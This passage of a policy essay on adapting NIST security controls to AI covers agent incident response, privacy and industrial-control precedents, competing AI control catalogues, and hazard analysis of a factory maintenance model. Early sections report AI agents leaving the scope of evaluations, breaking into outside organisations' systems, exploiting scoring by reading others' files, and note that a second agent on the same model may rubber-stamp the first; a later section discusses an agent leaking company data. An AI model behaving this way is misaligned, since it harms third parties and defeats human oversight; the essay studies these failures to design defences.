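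Agents also act far more often than people give them instructions. In BeyondTrust research reported by Lebanon24, coding agents sought to run about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten per request. Few of those commands would have tested a limit, but no person had written any of them out.

Another advantage of treating the agent as an insider is that an organisation does not need to determine what the agent is trying to do. Narrow permissions and logs that insiders cannot alter guard against an agent for the same reasons they guard against a malicious, careless or misinformed employee.

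Some insider controls do not carry over to AI agents. Background checks and the threat of dismissal have no effect on a model. Requiring a second person to approve a payment guards against a dishonest employee, but a second agent built on the same model may approve whatever the first one proposes. In other ways an agent is easier to control than an employee, because its operator can record everything it does, pause all its copies, and put it through the same situation again.

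The main argument against comparing AI agents to untrustworthy insiders is that the comparison can hide other people's mistakes. Anthropic mainly blamed its test software and operational failures for its three cases. If it had treated them only as an insider's work, it would have looked for better ways to restrain its models while the test machines stayed online. Security specialists also mainly blamed the software and operational failures. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many in the field would see the error as "sloppy", and that an ordinary cybersecurity company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes.

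The comparison can also draw attention away from training and task design. An employer usually did not create a dishonest employee's motive, but a developer may have created an agent's tendency to break rules by rewarding it. If a test scores only the final answer, an agent that finds the solution in someone else's files gets the same score as one that solves the problem. A stronger barrier would protect the files, but the scoring would still encourage the next agent to look for a way in. Somani and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by defining loss of control as a failure of human oversight.

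These objections are persuasive about how to explain an incident, but they do not weaken the case for strong barriers. Before an evaluation, an organisation should assume that the agent will find any gap in those barriers. After an incident, it should examine the configuration, the task and the training before it blames the agent. The agencies' advice allows for this, because they want voluntary reports to explain why the agent acted as it did. An organisation that adopted the technical controls but skipped the investigation could easily repeat the mistake with its next model.

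### Organisations outside the test

About half of the disclosed incidents reached outside parties, including Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, according to a TechRadar article. None of these parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the article criticises the agencies for writing from the laboratories' point of view. Its author is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor that may benefit if companies decide they need more protection. The author estimates, from a personal tally, that the true number of incidents is over 80.

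The delays the article lists are stronger evidence. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. With that retention period, the Australian agency would have had six days after the notice to save its logs from the day of the breach, and the three companies would have lost theirs about a month before Google's confirmation.

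Under Practice 8, an AI company should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including organisations that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. But the practices contain little advice on what victims should do. Under Practice 6, for example, the AI company revokes the credentials it controls, so a victim has to find and cancel any others that the agent obtained.

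TechRadar recommends that companies make themselves easy for AI developers to contact, keep logs for longer, and record an agent's activity in the system where it acts, in a log the agent cannot access. The advice is sensible, even though it comes from an interested source. TechRadar also objects that the agencies' list of things to monitor omits accounts and access tokens. That is a fair point about monitoring, but the agencies' document does refer to a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes.

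The article criticises the definition for excluding prompt injection and backdoors, but this matters less to victims. For Hugging Face, a break-in by an agent is a cybersecurity incident whatever caused the agent's behaviour, and its ordinary controls against intruders apply. The main thing it needs from the AI company is early warning.

### NIST's plans for incident guidance

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report (IR) 8621 on 2 November. The report covers NIST's May workshop, which had more than 400 participants, and sets out the plan to split the incident response guide into a Part A for cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B for other harms. MeriTalk reports that it also describes a separate document on agents that leave the scope of their task during training and evaluation. This matches the October practices.

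One event could require both parts. In the Anthropic cases, the victims would need Part A because someone else's software had broken into their systems. Anthropic would need Part B because its own systems were intact but its models had acted in ways it did not intend. The factory would need Part A for the supplier's hidden text and Part B for the agent's use of the password.

Staff could lose time deciding which part to follow. Workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. NIST could give both parts the same first steps: stop the agent, revoke its credentials, preserve the evidence and warn anyone outside the organization who may be at risk.

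Stopping the agent may take more than disconnecting one computer. ExecutiveGov reports that participants noted an agent can have access to many tools and connected services. The maintenance agent might have accounts in the purchasing system, the repair calendar and a supplier's ordering site. To withdraw its permissions quickly, staff would need a list of all three, prepared before anything went wrong.

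NIST has not committed to Part B. Without it, a factory whose agent changed orders but did not break into any system would have to rely on the October practices, which the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents.

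## Other ways to control harms without an attacker

Incident guidance mostly helps after a system has done harm. To prevent the harm, an organisation needs controls chosen for that harm, and NIST's method of starting from attacks does not reliably produce them. There are at least four alternatives, and NIST has already used the first two, for privacy and for industrial safety.

| Approach | Where the controls come from | Who assesses them | What it tends to miss |
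|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the catalogue | A new kind of harm, with its own controls and risk model | Specialists in that harm, alongside security assessors | Harms outside the new category |
| Write safety into an overlay | Existing controls, adjusted so that they do not endanger people | Assessors who know both security and the physical process | Errors by equipment that works as configured |
| Build a separate or combined catalogue | Good practice from many sources, or a list of threats | Outside auditors, customers or the organisation itself | Dangers peculiar to one system |
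| Derive controls from hazards | The losses that one system could cause | People who know that system well | How likely each loss is |

### Widening the catalogue: how privacy got in

NIST added privacy controls to SP 800-53 in Revision 4, published in 2013. It put them in Appendix J, separate from the security controls, and sorted them into eight families, such as Transparency and Use Limitation. In a slide presentation, NIST (2015) placed these families beside the eight privacy principles that the US government uses, and the two lists are very similar.

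An agency could now look up a privacy control, but it still had no good way to judge how much risk a system posed to people's privacy. NIST's existing method rated the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which works for a stolen file of medical records. *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (Brooks, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that people understood much less about privacy risks beyond unauthorised access.

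One of their examples is the smart meter, which sends a power company detailed readings of a household's electricity use. Someone can work out from the readings when the house is occupied and which appliances are running. The company is entitled to hold the readings and nobody has broken into its systems, but the household may still be harmed.

In another example, the Department of Veterans Affairs listed the risks of a research programme on veterans' genes. Even without a breach, participants might misjudge how much they had agreed to share, or change their behaviour because they felt they had lost their medical privacy, and someone might use the information to discriminate against a group in employment or insurance.

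Brooks and colleagues therefore proposed a separate risk model. It is built around the "problematic data action", an operation on personal information that could create a problem for the people concerned. An agency estimates how likely the operation is to create a problem and how serious the effect would be. The model comes with three objectives, which do for privacy roughly what confidentiality, integrity and availability do for security:

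- predictability, meaning that people can form reliable expectations of what a system does with their information;
- manageability, meaning that staff can correct, delete or selectively disclose it;
- disassociability, meaning that the system links information to a person no more than it needs to.

Starting an assessment from an operation instead of a breach can change what evidence the assessor looks for. In the earlier test, the hiring model rejected 10% of suitable applicants from group A and 44% from group B. A security assessor asks how likely someone is to steal or alter the applications, and could do this well without seeing these rejection rates. An assessor who treated the screening itself as a possible problem would have a reason to ask for them.

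NIST reports that organisations in its pilot projects used the model to find new privacy risks, rank them and explain them to senior managers before choosing controls. This is encouraging, but the account comes from the model's developer and includes no figures.

In Revision 5, published in 2020, NIST removed the appendix and distributed the privacy controls through the main catalogue. Some are in a new family on processing personal information and transparency (PT). NIST also created a privacy baseline that applies regardless of a system's impact level. The baseline therefore avoids the problem with the hiring model, whose impact level does not reflect unfair rejections. For its predictive AI overlay, NIST has proposed four items from the PT family, which cover consent, data tags, public notices and especially sensitive information.

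Each federal agency has a senior privacy official who approves the privacy plan and reviews the evidence before a system is authorised, so security staff do not have to judge privacy alone.

The addition of privacy controls is the best evidence that SP 800-53 can cover a harm that needs no attacker. It also shows how much work this takes, since NIST needed controls, objectives, a risk model and a baseline, and seven years passed between the privacy appendix and the merged catalogue. The privacy controls cover only part of the AI problem. They apply to the hiring model because it processes details about people, but not to the factory's pump model, which uses vibration and temperature data.

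Brooks and colleagues also warn that privacy problems can begin outside the part of a system that an official authorises. This would be common with AI. If a supplier trained the hiring model on one employer's past decisions, the disparity comes from a process that the recruiting company never ran and its assessors never examined.

### Writing safety into an overlay: industrial control

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as the opening of valves in a waterworks. Appendix F of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) contains an overlay for OT. NIST describes the overlay as a partial tailoring of SP 800-53 at all three impact levels, for use in every industrial sector.

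A security control can itself be dangerous in some settings. Under AC-11, Device Lock, an idle screen locks and stays locked until the user logs in again. In an office, this stops a passer-by from changing records. But in a control room, an operator who sees the pressure rising may have only seconds to open a valve, and entering a password could take too long.

NIST lets an organisation adapt AC-11, the device lock control, where operators must be able to respond immediately in an emergency. As a compensating control, it suggests putting the display in an area that only permitted people can enter. The protection is not identical, because anyone in the area can use the console. The organisation therefore has to record why it could not implement the original control, how the substitute gives equivalent protection, and that it accepts any remaining risk.

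NIST treats AC-7, the limit on failed logins, in a similar way. Operators of continuous processes often stay logged in, so the organisation may record failed attempts and raise an alarm. It keeps the limit for accounts and workstations that the process does not need all the time, such as those of administrators and engineers.

AI overlays could use such exceptions too. One possible addition to the predictive AI overlay is SI-07(05), which requires an automated response when software checks find that someone has altered a file. The factory might use it to shut down the pump model after any unexpected change. That would stop poisoned predictions, but it could also leave the pumps unmonitored over a weekend. An overlay written with safety in mind could require the factory to start manual inspections as soon as the model stops.

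The OT overlay also adds CP-12 (Safe Mode) and SI-17 (Fail-Safe Procedures) at every impact level, though neither is in any of the ordinary baselines. For AI, SI-17 is still only a possible addition. The OT overlay also adds training on suspicious or unusual behaviour to the moderate and high baselines. The examples include a process that shuts down for no known reason and a change that the operator did not make. Staff can report either one without knowing whether an intruder or a fault caused it.

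NIST gives a written rationale when it adds a control to an OT baseline or removes one. For AC-17(10), which requires a system to authenticate remote commands, the rationale mentions injury and death. The sample AI entries have no rationale field and end with attack codes. If the AI template had one, NIST could include a control because of the harm it prevents, even when no attack code applies.

The OT overlay requires assessors to fully understand the site's health, safety and environmental risks as well as its security policies. They must also avoid disturbing the process, so they may have to wait for a planned shutdown. People with these skills are scarce, and NIST removed the requirement for independent penetration testers from the high baseline because some organisations may not be able to find qualified ones.

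Even so, the OT overlay leaves much of industrial safety to other disciplines. It is still designed to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and many of its additions concern remote access and unauthorised commands. Suppose an engineer sets a boiler's pressure limit too high when commissioning it. The boiler may burst even though the controller follows its settings and nobody has tampered with it. Industrial firms normally look for such mistakes in a separate safety review. A model that misses failing pumps is a similar case, and an AI overlay that copied only the OT format would probably not cover it unless someone also carried out a safety review.

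### Building a separate or combined catalogue

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, proposed a new catalogue of safety and security controls for the most capable general-purpose models, to play the part that SP 800-53 plays in cybersecurity. They wanted NIST to write it or, failing that, an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies. They advised developers to use SP 800-53 for ordinary system security, and other guidance for the rest, until the new catalogue existed.

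They expected that developers could find possible safeguards more easily and check whether their own set was complete, and that outsiders could compare developers. General principles make that comparison hard, because two companies can both claim to "manage risk". With a numbered control, an assessor can compare how each company implements it.

Ee and colleagues would not choose the controls from attacks alone. They describe three ways to organise the work:

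| Starting point | What it is good for | Weakness that Ee and colleagues identify |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, such as governing and measuring risk | Safeguards that help against known and unknown risks | Hard to set priorities or to check coverage of particular threats |
| Stages of development | Dealing with problems early, and continuing after release | Can leave out work that belongs to no single stage |
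| Threats | Understanding how hostile people operate | Covers only hostile actors |

They recommend starting with functions, because the existing guidance is most detailed there, and then adding the other two starting points. They would also extend the list of threats to include harmful uses of a model as well as attacks on it, which would cover the fraudster who uses an ordinary speech generator. COSAiS mainly uses the third starting point, and they state its limitation plainly.

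In their view, the purpose of having many controls is defence in depth, which means several independent safeguards against the same danger. They illustrate it with a 1961 accident in which a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one of the bombs failed.

Suppose each of four safeguards fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000:

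0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The failures at Goldsboro were not independent, because the break-up of the aircraft made two mechanisms useless and the fall disengaged another. An AI company could have the same problem with four monitors built on similar models. A catalogue can help the company find four controls, but the company also has to check whether one event could defeat them all.

In 2023, Ee and colleagues knew of no comparably comprehensive catalogue for AI. Several partial candidates now exist, and some cover harms without an attacker more fully than others.

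**ISO/IEC 42001** is the international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. Annex A has 38 controls, and an organisation states which of them apply and why it has left out the others. Outside auditors can then certify the organisation. The annex covers non-adversarial harm quite directly, since its controls include assessing a system's effects on individuals, groups and society, checking data quality, and monitoring a system in use. Huwyler criticises the standard for lacking a mature set of controls matched to specific AI threats. That is a drawback for a security team, but controls for harms without an attacker, such as an unfair hiring model, don't need to be matched to threats.

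The standard has a different weakness for such a model. It requires the company to have a process for assessing effects on people, but lets the company decide what result is acceptable. An auditor could certify a company with a well-documented assessment even if its model still rejects 44% of suitable applicants from group B.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, released the **AI Controls Matrix** in July 2025. It has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and extends the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services. Providers can assess themselves with an accompanying questionnaire, which is cheaper than an audit but gives customers less assurance. The matrix is closer to SP 800-53 in its level of detail. One of its threat categories is model failure or malfunction, and it includes assessments of impact and bias. It therefore covers some errors explicitly, although most of its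 domains come from cloud security.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) combines security and safety in one list of threats. The security part has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 narrower techniques. The safety part has 25 categories of harmful content that users might enter or a system might produce.

The safety categories can apply without an attacker, for instance when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who asked an innocent question. But Chang and colleagues define AI safety as including reliable and fair behaviour, and a list of harmful content covers only part of that. Neither the hiring model's output, the word "reject", nor the pump model's worst error, a missing warning, is toxic text or imagery. The framework also lists threats and leaves most of the controls to the organisation, so it could help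 a company decide what to test but would not replace SP 800-53.

Chang and colleagues compare their framework with others on seven points, including content safety and supply chains. They give their own framework a "yes" on all seven, and give no other framework more than one "yes". Cisco sells security products and chose the seven points, so the comparison is mainly useful as a description of what the company wanted to cover.

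Huwyler's own taxonomy is an example of a wider list. Three of its nine domains are biases, unreliable outputs and drift, which can all occur without an attacker. He placed 36 of the 133 incidents he classified, or 27%, under unreliable outputs. He found few cases of bias and drift, and suspects that companies seldom disclose them. If NIST added domains like these to its starting list, it could keep its present method and still find controls for errors. It would have to describe each failure in enough detail to match a control to it, and "bias" alone is too broad.

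### Deriving controls from hazards

Hazard analysis starts from the losses to be avoided and works back to the conditions that could cause them. Nancy Leveson developed one form of it, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and she and John Thomas describe it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA's main idea is that accidents can happen even when every part works, because the parts send each other the wrong instructions or lack the information to send the right ones.

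In the analysis, the team first defines the losses and hazards, then draws how the parts of the system control each other, looks for instructions that could be unsafe, and asks why someone or something might give them. NIST's predictive-maintenance case suits the method well. In it, a model reads sensor data, predicts failures and automatically issues work orders, and the organisation later updates the model based on the maintenance that was actually needed. The illustration below applies the analysis to the factory.

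**Losses and hazards.** The loss to avoid is an injury to a worker. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to the loss in bad conditions. Here the hazard is that a pump keeps running when a part is about to break. Inverting the hazard gives the first constraint, which is that the factory must repair or stop a pump before a dangerous part breaks.

**The control structure.** Engineers train and update the model. The model's predictions go to the work-order system, which assigns repairs to the maintenance crew. Information comes back through sensor readings and the crew's repair records. Operators can stop a pump by hand.

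**Unsafe control actions.** The team considers four ways each instruction, here the work order, could be unsafe. It could be missing when needed, given when it should not be, badly timed, or ended too soon.

| Unsafe control action | Constraint | Closest SP 800-53 control |
|---|---|---|
| The system issues no order for a pump that is about to fail | Staff inspect every pump at fixed intervals, even without an order | SI-17, if the factory lists missed failures |
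| The system sends the crew to a healthy pump while another is failing | Unnecessary orders stay below a number the crew can handle | SA-15(01), if a quality metric counts them |
| The system issues the order too late for a repair | Every order leaves time to get parts and do the work | SA-15(01), if a quality metric measures the warning time |
| The system closes the order before the crew has finished | Only someone who has checked the pump can close an order | AC-06, by letting the system's account open orders but not close them |

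SP 800-53 has a usable control for each row, but three of the four help only if the factory fills in the right details. The analysis supplies those details. Take the third row. The factory's model missed four of the last 50 failures, so it predicted 46, or 92%. Suppose a repair takes two days to arrange, and six of the 46 warnings came later than that. Only 40 of the 50 warnings were then of any use:

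share of failures with a useful warning = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%

A developer who had not thought about the crew would probably choose the first figure as the quality metric, and an assessor could mark SA-15(01) as satisfied based on that figure.

**Loss scenarios.** In the last step, the team asks how each unsafe action could come about. For the first row, there are several possible reasons why the system might issue no order:

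- An intruder has planted false readings. AC-06 and other controls that NIST matched to poisoning address this.
- A sensor has frozen at a normal value. SI-10 checks whether inputs are valid, but the factory would have to tell it to reject readings that never change.
- The crew has stopped making its rounds because the model is usually right, so nobody notices its mistakes. PL-04 could make the rounds a rule.
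- The model has learned from its own success that early signs of wear are harmless.

As an example of the last scenario, suppose the system orders work on 20 pumps in a month. The crew replaces a worn bearing in 15 of them and finds nothing wrong with the other five. None of the 20 pumps fails. If the repair records contain only failures, the next update will treat all 20 orders as false alarms, and the new model may ignore the vibration that revealed the 15 worn bearings. The crew can prevent this by recording the condition of every part it removes.

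No control in SP 800-53 fits this scenario closely. SI-18 covers only the quality of personal information. Under CM-02, the factory would document its data pipeline, which would show that repair records feed the model but not that they leave out the bearings. The problem comes from a step in NIST's description of the use case, and someone reading a list of attacks would have little reason to notice it.

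The example also shows why one analysis can cover both safety and security. The intruder and the frozen sensor appear in the same list because they lead to the same missing order. Regular inspections help against both, and against causes nobody has thought of.

### An application to a frontier AI agent

Simon Mylius tried the method on a more advanced system in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He used a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch concerned the danger that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company might send sensitive information out of the company without permission. Mylius listed unsafe control actions, then worked out scenarios that could lead to some of them.

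He found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. He recommends it as a supplement to the methods AI companies already use, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, and to check what those methods leave out. He also suggests that language models could take on more of the human experts' work because the procedure is systematic.

The result is useful, but it concerns only the quality of an analysis, because nobody built the agent, added the new safeguards and measured whether fewer leaks occurred. Someone who spends a long time on a system with any careful method may also find causes that an earlier author missed. A better test would give two similar teams the same system and the same number of days, have only one use STPA, and ask outside experts to judge the causes each found.

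His suggestion about language models also needs testing. A model could quickly fill in the four kinds of unsafe action for every instruction in a factory. It would have less information about whether the crew really makes its rounds, and readers could miss that gap in a long, tidy table.

### What the alternatives cost

**Duplicate audits.** The recruiting company could easily have one assessor for SP 800-53, another for ISO/IEC 42001 and a customer who wants the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire completed. All three may ask who can change the model. If the company also follows the CIS guides, it has a fourth list to compare. Each added catalogue requires some new work and some that staff have already done under another name.

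AI guidance overlaps considerably. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes an earlier project at Georgetown University in which researchers collected 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents and reduced them to 258, or about one for every 30. Some of the originals conflicted, so organisations could not always follow all of them. This overlap suggests that another catalogue should come with a table showing which existing controls it repeats. The figures do not show how much money organisations waste, because one piece of evidence can often satisfy several recommendations.

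Widening SP 800-53 or using an overlay avoids much of the duplication, since the organisation keeps one plan and one authorisation. Crichton and colleagues also favour building on existing processes wherever possible, because AI models and the tools around them are software.

**Diluted expertise.** A single process may give difficult questions to people who are not trained to answer them, as with the fairness test for the hiring model. NIST's privacy precedent deals with this by having a separate official review the work. Its OT precedent requires the assessors themselves to understand safety, which is simpler in theory but harder to staff.

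The privacy arrangement looks more practical for AI because the specialists needed vary so much. Assessing the hiring model requires knowledge of employment law, and assessing the pump model requires knowledge of pumps. Few organisations could find one assessor who knew both subjects and SP 800-53.

**STPA is hard to standardise.** Two assessors can agree on whether a login limit is five attempts, but two STPA teams may draw the same factory differently. One might leave out the repair records and so never find the problem with the bearings. An assessor can check that every constraint leads to a control, but the drawing behind those constraints may still be incomplete.

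STPA also does not estimate likelihood, so it can produce more constraints than an organisation has the resources to meet. The factory would need its own records to set priorities. If 25 pumps fail each year and the model misses 8% of failures, the factory can expect two misses a year. Inspections that caught half of them would leave one, and the factory could weigh this against the cost of the inspectors' time. The factory would have no such figures for a failure that has never happened.

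NIST could reduce these difficulties by publishing a completed hazard analysis with each use case in its overlays. A factory would start from the published analysis, add its own equipment and working habits, and explain any constraint it left out, much as it already does for controls it removes from a baseline. Assessors could then spend most of their time on the differences. A small firm would not have to start from nothing, which is the hardest part, but it would still need someone to walk round the factory and check that the analysis was accurate.
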